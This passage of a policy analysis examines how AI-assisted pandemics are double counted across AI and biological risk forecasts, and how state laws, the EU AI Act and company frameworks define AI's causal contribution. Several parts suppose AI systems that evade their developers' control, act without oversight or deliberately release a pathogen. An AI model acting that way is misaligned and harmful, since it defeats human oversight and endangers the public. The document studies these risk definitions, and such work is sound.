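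In an invented example, the chance that somebody starts a dangerous outbreak in a given decade is 3%, and one such outbreak in ten becomes a pandemic, so the risk of a pandemic is 0.3%. AI help to attackers then triples the chance of an outbreak to 9%, which would bring the risk to 0.9%. But health agencies also use AI to spot outbreaks early, and only one in twenty now becomes a pandemic, so the risk is 0.45%. AI has raised the risk by half, which is the net effect of one large harm and one large benefit. An analyst who estimated the two effects separately would know that both the attackers' access to AI and the health agencies' monitoring deserved attention, without deciding whether the pandemic was an "AI risk".

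Chin also traces step-by-step pathways from an initial hazard to the eventual harm for six catastrophic risks from AI, including CBRN weapons, sudden loss of control and gradual loss of control. An AI system that escaped control and then used a biological weapon would fit more than one of these pathways, so anyone who attached probabilities to them would have to take care not to count it twice.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, instead divides risks into *decisive* and *accumulative*. ("Decisive" here is unrelated to decisive help.) A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and either kills everyone or cripples civilisation for good. An accumulative one builds up through smaller, connected disruptions that gradually cross critical thresholds. A pandemic that killed several million people would not be decisive, but it could be one of these disruptions. It would then be both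 a biological catastrophe and a step towards something worse. It is reasonable to count both the pandemic and the later collapse, because they are different outcomes, but the pandemic's deaths should be counted only once.

### Assessments that put AI inside other hazards

RAND, an American research organisation, prepared a *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) for the US government. It covers AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts. AI is an odd member of this list because the report treats it largely as something that could amplify the other hazards. A 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, also treats AI as something that changes other hazards.

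Righetti does this with numbers in a model of attacks by lone actors. The model's outcome is an epidemic, and AI appears only as one factor in how many people could start one. In his AI scenario, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which he equates with 12,000 additional expected deaths per year, or about $100 billion in damage. These are averages over many years, and in most years nobody would die. If AI affects only how often such epidemics happen, the figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

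This approach counts each epidemic only once and can include AI's benefits to defenders. It also suits an official who is responsible for pandemics and wants to know why the risk is changing. It is less convenient for an official responsible for AI, who would have to collect AI's contribution from the chapters on every other hazard. It also handles AI-initiated attacks awkwardly, because a model of how many people can make a pathogen doesn't count an attacker that isn't a person.

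According to a Scientific American analysis of how AI might cause human extinction, a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave some survivors, but pandemics are a plausible extinction threat. If that is right, pandemics account for part of the extinction risk from AI, and an analyst who adds a separate estimate of extinction from engineered pandemics may count some of the same events twice.

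### How to count one pandemic once

Suppose an analyst imagines 100 equally likely futures. Engineered pandemics occur in six of them, and catastrophes in which AI plays an essential part occur in ten. Four futures are on both lists, because in those four people cause a pandemic with decisive help from AI. Adding six to ten gives 16, but only 12 futures contain a catastrophe. In general,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

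which here is 6% + 10% − 4% = 12%. There are several ways to arrange the rows so that they add up correctly:

| Counting rule | Biological | AI | Both | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every heading that fits | 6 | 10 | – | 16 |
| By the weapon or mechanism | 6 | 6 | – | 12 |
| By whether AI was essential | 2 | 10 | – | 12 |
| Separate row for the overlap | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |

All the rules except the top one give the right total, but AI's share of the catastrophes is half under one rule and five-sixths under another. An advocate for either field could choose the rule that gives it the larger share without saying anything false. The separate row is the most informative because a reader can work out the other two arrangements from it.

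Even if the analyst doesn't know the size of the overlap, the chance of at least one catastrophe must be between the larger of the two estimates (10%) and their sum (16%). The sum would be right if no future were counted in both estimates.

The same arithmetic applies to longer lists of risks. MIT's Delphi panel gave each of 18 risk categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Those chances add up to at least 180%, which can't be a probability. The total could be an expected number of catastrophes, at least 1.8, but only if nobody counted the same event in two categories.

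### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Williams, who wrote up the tournament's results on biological risk with the institute, reports that it had 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The participants considered AI and engineered pathogens in separate questions.

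Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI, gives the wording of the extinction question. It asked for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". One of the pathogen questions, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces, asked whether a genetically engineered pathogen would be "the cause of death" within five years for more than 1% of humans. Everything depends on the word "cause". If attackers succeeded with decisive help from AI, the pathogen would be the cause of death in the medical sense, while AI would be a but-for cause of the whole event. A forecaster could therefore include a sufficiently deadly attack in both answers. (The test cases would count in neither, because several million people are less than 0.1% of humanity.)

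The institute kept questions about catastrophic and extinction risk from pathogens out of the main tournament because it worried that written discussion might produce dangerous information. Participants answered these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons, so there is no record of whether their answers included AI-assisted attacks.

One team, summarizing the arguments about an AI catastrophe that killed at least 10% of humanity, reported that many forecasters had mentioned a "super pathogen" that an AI might develop or release, by accident or on purpose. This is close to an AI-initiated attack. Another team listed the use of narrower AI in areas that already carried catastrophic risks, including pathogens, a description that could easily cover AI-assisted pandemics. So at least some participants counted events under AI that would also have met the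 wording of a pathogen question.

The superforecasters' median estimates, all for the period to 2100, show how much difference this could make:

| Risk | More than 10% of humans die within 5 years | Fewer than 5,000 survive |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Non-anthropogenic risks | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
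| Sum of the rows above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| All causes, as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

The questions allow double counting. If every catastrophe from an engineered pathogen were also an AI catastrophe, the combined risk would be 2.13% instead of 2.93%. For extinction, the overlap could be at most 0.01 percentage points, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty about AI, so double counting can't have distorted the superforecasters' extinction figures by much.

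Widespread double counting should also make the individual risks add up to more than the estimate for all causes. They add up to less, and for extinction to less than half. This is some evidence against widespread double counting but not proof, because the estimate for all causes includes dangers that nobody named, and medians from separate questions needn't add up. The pathogen figures also come from the survey after the tournament, which only 73 of the 89 superforecasters completed.

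An event can also go uncounted because no forecasting question covers it. The tournament's experts gave higher figures than the superforecasters for deaths from engineered pathogens, but the two groups roughly agreed on specific routes such as laboratory leaks and bioweapons. Williams suggests that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system that intentionally releases a pathogen. The bioweapons questions covered states and non-state actors, but the tournament defined a non-state actor as an individual, group or organisation without official ties to a government, so it isn't clear that a release by an AI system would count.

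The question on laboratory leaks suggests a useful way to count doubtful cases. It may never become clear whether the pathogen in an outbreak escaped from a laboratory, so the institute planned to ask a panel of experts for the probability that it had. If they said 30%, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of a leak. The same method could be used for AI's help. If the panel thought there was a 30% chance that a pandemic had depended on AI, it would add 0.3 to the count of pandemics that did and 0.7 to the count of those that didn't. This would deal with uncertainty about the facts, but the panel would still need a definition of the help that counts.

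After the tournament, the institute asked a question similar to Ord's way of measuring a risk factor. Participants had to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100. Extinction from any cause counted, including a pandemic, whoever or whatever had started it. The superforecasters' median was 1%. Hadshar compares this with the same people's estimate of 0.225% for extinction *caused by AI* and reports that their forecasts more than quadrupled. Some of that increase could come from including other causes of extinction. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction from all causes, with no assumption about AGI, was also 1%. Taken literally, the two answers imply that AGI would add nothing to the overall risk, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their forecasts. Many of them probably read the AGI question as being about extinction by AI.

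People who gave high probabilities for AI risk also tended to give high ones for biological risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Overlap between the categories may have contributed a little, but the same people also gave higher estimates for the use of nuclear weapons, so a simpler explanation is that they were more pessimistic in general. The institute later checked the short-range forecasts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these and their beliefs about existential risk, so the track record so far doesn't show whose long-range estimates to trust.

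*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* nonetheless treats the tournament as the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes. The tournament may have been the best source when the report came out in 2023. But participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so whatever they assumed about AI's help to attackers is probably out of date.

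### AI "failure-modes" and engineered organisms on Metaculus

The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, looks much better suited to avoiding double counting. One question asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". Another, by the user Tamay, asks whether it will be due to "biotechnology or bioengineered organisms". Others cover nuclear war, climate change, nanotechnology and natural pandemics. The series defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years.

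An AI-assisted attack that killed so many people would clearly be due to a bioengineered organism, but it is doubtful whether it would also be due to an AI failure-mode. In one sense nothing would have failed, because the system did what its users asked. However, its safeguards would have failed, as would its developer's attempt to make it refuse. Forecasters will count the attack twice if they read "failure-mode" broadly enough to include these failures, and once otherwise.

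If each catastrophe had only one cause, the answers should add up to 100%. In one compilation of forecasts from the series, they add up to 132%: AI 34%, nuclear war 30%, bioengineering 27%, natural pandemics 11%, climate change 6%, nanotechnology 3% and everything else 21%. Counting AI-assisted pandemics twice can explain only part of the excess, because even if every bioengineered catastrophe were also an AI catastrophe, removing the overlap would subtract 27 points and leave 105%.

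Another explanation is that different people answer different questions. Metaculus has listed 468 forecasters and a combined answer of 25% for the AI question, and 219 forecasters and 27% for the biotechnology question. People who choose to answer a question about AI may well take AI risk more seriously than those who don't. Commenters on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the person who developed the series, make this point about inconsistent answers on Metaculus. One adds that several catastrophes could happen by 2100. This matters for questions about whether each kind will happen at all, because the answer to more than one could be yes. It shouldn't affect a question about the cause of a single catastrophe.

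The post also combines the answers, weighting forecasters by their past performance. In September 2023 the combined estimates were 6.16% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3.39% for one that nearly wiped out humanity. For biotechnology they were 1.52% and 0.07%. On these estimates, more than half of AI catastrophes would nearly wipe out humanity, compared with fewer than one in twenty biotechnology catastrophes.

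Moving an event from one heading to the other can therefore distort a forecast. Suppose an analyst gives AI-assisted pandemics a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. If she files them under biotechnology and applies that heading's ratio, they add about 0.05 percentage points to the risk of near-extinction. If she files them under AI, they add about 0.55 points. The pathogens are just as deadly either way, so the roughly tenfold difference comes only from the choice of heading. The high ratio for AI presumably reflects fears of a hostile superintelligence, so it doesn't apply to a pandemic started by a few people with a chatbot's help.

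The same question comes up more openly on Manifold, a play-money prediction market site, where one market is on whether AI will kill more than one in twenty people within three months, at some point before 2030. A commenter there said the most likely route was someone using AI short of superintelligence to create a pandemic, then asked, "Would that even count?"

Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* is more explicit. Its rules require the AI's actions to be unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators, which excludes cases where an AI gives attackers the help they asked for. The rules also exclude incidents where the operators knew of the risk and ignored it. So a million deaths might not count if a company knew its agents might escape, ran them anyway and lost control of them. Both markets are far too small for their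 prices to mean much.

### Half of twelve per cent

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay entered in a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest, divides AI risk more carefully. It estimates a risk of about 12% for all AGI-related existential catastrophes, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, and attributes half of that risk to loss of control. The essay explicitly avoids double counting. If a misaligned, power-seeking AGI undermined people's ability to reason about events and a nuclear war followed, the catastrophe would count only as loss of control. An engineered pandemic that people caused with an AGI still under human control would count in the half that doesn't involve loss of control.

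The calculation starts with Metaculus forecasters, who in May 2023 gave a 38% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46% chance that a global catastrophe would be due to an AI failure mode. Multiplying these gives about 17%. Dividing by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives about 26% for an AGI-related catastrophe, assuming AGI arrives by then. The essay assigns 35% of this to loss of control and 65% to everything else, using a tree of scenarios that differ in competition, the speed of AI progress, the number of leading AI systems and whether they are aligned. It then estimates how often humanity would fail to recover, which leaves 5.7% for loss of control and 6.0% for the rest.

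The 46% refers to AI "failure-modes". If the forecasters who gave that figure thought of AI-assisted pandemics as biotechnology, they didn't include them in the 46%. The essay would then be taking 65% of a number that mostly represented loss of control and relabelling it as misuse and similar dangers. Its estimate for loss of control would be too low, and the true risk of AI-assisted pandemics would be missing from the calculation. If the forecasters read "failure-mode" broadly, the essay's method makes more sense.

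The result also depends on the overall estimate it starts from. According to the essay, changing that estimate would change all the others by the same multiple. Using the later Metaculus figure of 25% instead of 46%, with everything else unchanged, would lower the 11.7% to about 6.4%.

The even split applies only to existential catastrophes. Among catastrophes from which humanity recovers, the essay attributes 10.9 of 14.3 percentage points, or about three-quarters, to causes other than loss of control. On these estimates, lowering the threshold from existential risk to include large but survivable disasters reduces loss of control's share of the total. Loss of control may account for an even smaller share of events like the test cases, which involve far fewer deaths than even the essay's recoverable catastrophes, though the essay gives no figures for events of that size.

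### A narrower question with a higher answer

AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asked some respondents how likely they thought "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity was. Their median answer was 5%. It asked others about the same outcome caused by human *inability to control* future advanced AI systems, and their median answer was 10%, although the second question covers only part of the risk in the first. AI Impacts didn't ask these questions to measure misuse, and subtracting the loss-of-control figure from the overall figure to estimate it would give a negative number.

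Subtraction would therefore put the risk from misuse and everything else at minus 5%, which is impossible. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But the pattern appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so random differences between the groups are unlikely to explain it fully. The narrower question describes how the disaster might happen, and people often judge an outcome more likely after reading how it could come about.

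Careful survey methods don't make people's answers to a broad question and a narrow one consistent with each other. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, and that the researchers paid people to take part and concealed the topic in the invitations to reduce bias. They also had volunteers think aloud while answering draft questions. These methods help reduce bias in who answers and help respondents understand each question.

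The broad question can easily include misuse, such as an AI-assisted pandemic. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question, word for word, to language models. Its supplementary material sets out categories of AI risk, and the first example under malicious use is AI-assisted bioterrorism. The models' 10% estimate is poor evidence about the actual risk, since they learned from what people have written about it, but the categories support the broad reading of the question.

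People who disagree about extinction can also give more similar estimates on a broader question. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups' estimates were much closer, at 30% and 40%, when the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The longer period may explain part of the convergence. A biosecurity agency can learn very little from agreement on such a broad question, because sceptical and concerned people could give similar answers while thinking of different events.

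Forecasters of AI-assisted pandemics would do better to ask first how likely it is that a deliberate epidemic will kill more than a million people by a certain date, and then, if one does, how likely it is that the attackers would have failed without AI. Any total would then include the probability of the epidemic only once. Multiplying the two answers would give the probability of an epidemic that depended on AI, which each reader could count as either an AI risk or a pandemic risk. After a real attack, someone would still have to judge whether the attackers would have failed without AI. The tournament's method for laboratory leaks, which counts fractions of an event, would probably suit that judgment better than a yes or no.

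## Definitions in law and in AI companies' safety policies

Legislators, unlike forecasters, can't wait for a real attack before they decide whether AI made the difference, because companies have to know in advance which catastrophes they must plan for. California, New York and Illinois define these catastrophes in almost the same way, including both biological attacks that people carry out with AI's help and AI systems that escape control.

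### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

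The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
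- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the act, the harm threshold applies to all three kinds of behaviour. A model that helped somebody make a weapon too weak to reach the threshold would therefore pose no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* instead lists the threshold and the three kinds of behaviour as four separate dangers.

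The threshold is very low by the standards of AI risk research. MIT's Delphi survey started at 1 million deaths, and every test case ends with several million. An earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. The act's financial threshold may be harder to meet than the survey's, however, because it counts only damage to or loss of property. An outbreak that killed few people but shut down trade for a season might not qualify.

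An attack that would have failed without the AI system's help fits the weapons pathway well. The AI-initiated attack fits the other two pathways, since releasing a deadly pathogen would be murder if a human did it, and the system would presumably have escaped someone's control. The laboratory accident probably falls outside the definition because a pathogen that well-meaning scientists study is not ordinarily a weapon. The worsened outbreak seems to fall outside it too, unless the system that spread the misinformation had evaded control or committed one of the listed crimes.

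The delegated attack could fit two of SB 53's pathways at once. If attackers told AI agents to cause a pandemic and then left them to it, the attackers would have received help with a weapon, and the agents might also have acted without meaningful supervision. The second pathway depends on whether anyone was supervising the system, so it can apply even if someone intended the harm. SB 53 therefore doesn't divide catastrophes neatly into misuse and loss of control, though the legislature's findings mention "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and list biological attacks and loss of control as examples.

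### Help that attackers could get elsewhere

The act doesn't explain what makes a contribution "material". It also doesn't ask directly whether the attackers would have failed without the model, which is the but-for test. It deals with substitutable help through an exclusion instead. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that the public could also get, "in a substantially similar form", from some source that isn't a foundation model. (A foundation model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model of any size, so the term covers much more than frontier models.)

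This exclusion is narrower than the but-for test. If the attackers could have hired a biologist to tell them the same thing, the chatbot's help fails the but-for test because it made no difference to the outcome. But the exclusion wouldn't apply, because a private adviser's knowledge isn't publicly accessible. The exclusion also covers only information, so it wouldn't apply to an AI agent that placed orders or ran equipment, even if every fact the agent used was in a textbook.

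Other chatbots don't count as alternative sources either. If two systems are equally helpful, neither developer can claim that its own added nothing because attackers would have used the other. This seems to be one of the definition's better features. It leaves unclear how to treat a chatbot's answer that someone has copied onto a public website, since the website is not a foundation model but the answer came from one.

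The phrase "substantially similar form" is the hardest to apply. Suppose a chatbot uses public facts from forty journal articles to advise a novice about a mistake the novice has just made, and the advice itself isn't published anywhere. If a court found that advice substantially similar to the articles, it would exclude much of the help that uplift studies try to detect, since those studies measure how much a chatbot helps people beyond what they can find on the internet.

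### The vetoed bill, SB 1047

The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 addressed "critical harm" that was "caused or materially enabled" by a model the bill covered. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the first harm on the bill's list was the creation or use of a CBRN weapon that results in mass casualties, though the definition did not specify how many casualties that meant. The list also included large cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by models that act with limited human oversight, and any other grave harm of comparable severity. That last item might have covered the laboratory accident or the worsened outbreak.

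An unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* said the bill covered only marginal risks, "not bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable". It also predicted that judges would often ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the developer's act. That prediction is reasonable, but the bill didn't contain such a test. The bill's exclusion applied to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model.

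The LessWrong post *My takes on SB 1047* points out that, under the bill's "ordinary person" wording, a developer could still be liable for supplying public information that an ordinary person couldn't have reached. This might include a method published in a specialist journal. SB 53 dropped that wording, so the same journal article could now take the risk outside the definition if it gave the information in a similar enough form. However, unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't count information from smaller AI models as an alternative source.

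SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions, and any critical harms resulting from them, could be reliably attributed to it. A definition of causation is of little use if nobody can reconstruct what the model did, which is likely to be a serious problem after a pandemic. Records kept to meet this requirement would have shown what the attackers got from the model, but not what they would have done without it.

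### New York and the intervening human actor

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or serious criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

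The definition then added a rule for any harm that "an intervening human actor" inflicted. Such a harm would not count as a result of the developer's activities unless three conditions held:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
2. The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
3. Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

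This comes close to Hart and Honoré's principle that a free and deliberate act displaces earlier contributions, with an exception for developers who could have foreseen the attack and done something about it. When first introduced in the New York State Senate, the bill used a looser test of whether the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict the harm. That wording is about marginal risk, while the later wording is closer to the language of negligence.

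New York later dropped the clause. The governor approved the original act on 19 December 2025 (BillTrack50, 2025), but on 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that repealed and replaced the whole article (New York State Senate, 2026). The amended version is final, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, so the clause may technically have been in force for about a week. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), the text that takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and contains nothing about intervening human actors.

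The simplest explanation is that New York adopted California's whole definition and lost the clause in the process. The clause had also become less important. The original act prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so they had a strong interest in not being held responsible for other people's crimes. The replacement has no such ban and relies on publication and reporting, which a company can do without admitting responsibility for an attack.

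The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same definition in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), including the harm threshold, the three pathways and the exclusions. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main new requirement is that, from 2028, large developers must hire independent auditors each year to check their compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard, since developers deploy the same models across the country.

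### Two attacks under two definitions

The original RAISE clause and the definition in California's SB 53 can lead to different conclusions about the same attack. For example, a group might ask a chatbot for a method and receive what it would otherwise have read in a library book. Under SB 53, the developer can cite the book, and the exclusion applies if its account is similar enough in form, even if the group never opened the book and relied entirely on the chatbot.

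The original RAISE Act had no exclusion for public information. The chatbot's answers might have been a substantial factor, because the group's actual plan depended on them. But the third condition, that the harm be preventable, would have been hard to meet. If the chatbot had refused, the group would have gone to the library, so a safer design would not have prevented the attack. This condition is therefore something like the but-for test. A design that only delayed the group could still matter, because the clause also covered harm that the developer could have mitigated.

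Now suppose that the chatbot diagnoses one failure after another in the group's work, that no public source offers comparable advice, and that the group would have given up without the chatbot's help. The chatbot has then provided expert-level assistance with a biological weapon, and its contribution is plainly material. The case falls within SB 53 if the risk was foreseeable. A developer that had tested its models for this ability could hardly deny that it was.

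The same attack could have fallen outside the definition in the original RAISE clause. The help was a substantial factor, and a refusal would have stopped the group, but the attack also had to be foreseeable as a *probable* consequence of the developer's activities. Even in Righetti's scenario of capable AI without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker or very small group was about 1%. A developer could correctly call such an attack improbable while still foreseeing it as a possibility worth guarding against. Courts might have read "probable consequence" less literally, but under its ordinary meaning, the clause would have excluded the rare, enormous harms that the act was written to prevent.

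Help can also be decisive without being expert-level. If attackers needed a foreign-language document to cause a pandemic and could read it only because a chatbot translated it, the translation would be a but-for cause of the pandemic. It would probably not be expert-level assistance with a weapon, so SB 53 would not cover it. That seems right, because very few people would call the pandemic an AI catastrophe because of a translation, and a developer can't treat every translation request as a possible attack.

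### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", which it defines without using a number of deaths. The definition, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its AI Act website, requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models and to have a significant impact on the EU market. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

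Recital 110, part of the act's explanatory preamble, shows more clearly what the drafters had in mind. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, it counts serious consequences for public health and safety among systemic risks, so an AI-assisted pandemic is well within the act's concerns. It also lists conditions of misuse and a model's level of autonomy among the things that influence systemic risk. This treats misuse as affecting the size of the risk, which is closer to Ord's idea of a risk factor than to a separate category of risk.

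A voluntary Code of Practice offers providers a way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, its safety and security chapter requires them always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider therefore has to assess CBRN threats even if it considers terrorism a matter for the police. But the Code lists CBRN threats and loss of control as different risks, so the provider has to assess each separately.

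The word "specific" in the act works rather like a test of marginal risk, but it compares the most advanced models with less advanced ones, whereas most tests compare AI with no AI. The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter say in a statement with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* this comparison is the core of the definition. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and they want the European Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

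Suppose only the two best models can give attackers decisive help this year, but in three years hundreds of ordinary models can. The risk of a pandemic would then be greater, but it would no longer be specific to the most advanced capabilities, as the European approach requires. California's definition avoids this awkward result for models large enough to be covered, because it never counts help from other foundation models as an alternative. The European approach makes more sense as a way to focus a regulator's attention on new dangers than as a definition of an AI risk.

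### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The American laws and the European Code leave the most detailed definitions to companies. SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework that defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Signatories to the Code must describe the risk tiers they use and explain when they consider a risk acceptable. A company's own wording can therefore determine when it has to add safeguards.

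The companies' 2025 policies used several different causal tests. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracked a risk only if, among other things, it was "net new", meaning that the same kind of actor could not already cause the outcome at the same scale and cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. The framework gave tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline. That date is useful because it precedes capable chatbots, so a company cannot dismiss a risk by arguing that its model adds nothing to what competitors already offer.

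An attack can be "net new" even if AI's help was not decisive. If AI cut the cost of an attack by 90%, the attack at that price would be net new even if a particular group could have afforded the old price. The test concerns kinds of outcome, and OpenAI used it to choose which capabilities to track, not to classify individual attacks afterwards. Help from AI would still fail the test if a library could provide it just as well.

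Meta's 2025 framework set a more demanding condition for its highest risk level, that a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. A model that helped significantly, but not enough to enable the scenario, went in the level below. Read literally, "uniquely" brings back the problem of the two chatbots, because if two systems are equally helpful, neither is the only one that enables the attack. Meta could avoid this by using a world with no such AI as the baseline, but "uniquely" suggests a comparison with competitors' models.

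The other two companies based their thresholds on how much a model would help. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework referred to the additional expected harm from a model helping actors with low to medium resources. That is close to the difference between the risk with AI and the risk without it. Neither threshold requires that any particular attacker would have failed without the model.

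Companies have considerable freedom to change what they count as a dangerous level of help, and these thresholds can change quickly. Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

| Definition | Required contribution | Human actor | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The model causes or materially enables the harm | No special rule | Information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere |
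| Original RAISE Act (2025) | The developer's activities cause or materially enable the harm | A person's act breaks the link unless three conditions hold | No exclusion for public information |
| SB 53, the current RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | The developer's activities materially contribute, through a listed pathway | No special rule | Public information in similar form, unless its source is a foundation model; lawful federal activity |
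| EU AI Act | The risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities | Misuse influences the risk | Risks that less advanced models also pose |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | The outcome is "net new" | Compares the same kind of actor with and without AI | Outcomes already possible at the same scale and cost |
| Meta's framework (2025), highest level | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Part of the scenario | Significant help that falls short of enabling it |

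### Duties, liability and names

All these definitions determine what a company must do in advance, not who has to pay for a pandemic. Under the current RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the act if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes false statements. A developer that did everything the act requires would owe no penalty under it even if its model gave decisive help to an attacker, regardless of how many people died.

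The victims couldn't sue under the act either, because it creates no private right of action. They could still sue under other law, since the act leaves other legal duties and remedies in place. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* notes that American tort law already required AI developers to take reasonable care, whether or not SB 1047 passed. The plaintiffs would probably have to show that the developer was negligent and that its negligence caused their losses. The attackers' deliberate conduct would then matter again, because the RAISE Act expressly allows a large developer to argue that another person, entity or factor is responsible for the harm.

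The standard for reporting an event is also much lower than the standard for proving who caused it. In New York and Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and, separately, loss of control that causes death or injury. Three days into an outbreak, investigators might not know that somebody had started it deliberately. A sensible developer that found alarming conversations in its records would report them without waiting for proof. Under the European Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

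The statutory definitions are an equally poor guide to what to call the event. If attackers got decisive help from a model that took slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, or from a specialised biology model that was not general-purpose, SB 53 would not count the danger as a catastrophic risk, even if just as many people died. The California legislature's findings warn that smaller models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary, but the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies in the meantime. The exclusion for lawful federal activity likewise concerns the limits of a state's authority, though a government program that went wrong could kill people in the same way.

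## The arguments for counting misuse as AI risk

Legislators, AI companies and many researchers list misuse as an AI risk, mostly without arguing that it belongs there. For example, the Center for AI Safety begins its summary of catastrophic AI risks with malicious use ("People could intentionally harness powerful AIs to cause widespread harm") and goes straight on to examples and remedies. Readers have to infer the reasons from what these groups recommend and what they compare AI with.

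Those reasons amount to roughly four arguments. The numbered premises below are reconstructions, since none of the writers sets them out in this form. All four arguments are open to the objection that they show that AI developers should work to prevent AI-assisted pandemics, but not that such a pandemic would be an AI catastrophe.

### The prevention argument

1. A risk is an AI risk if decisions about AI can substantially lower it.
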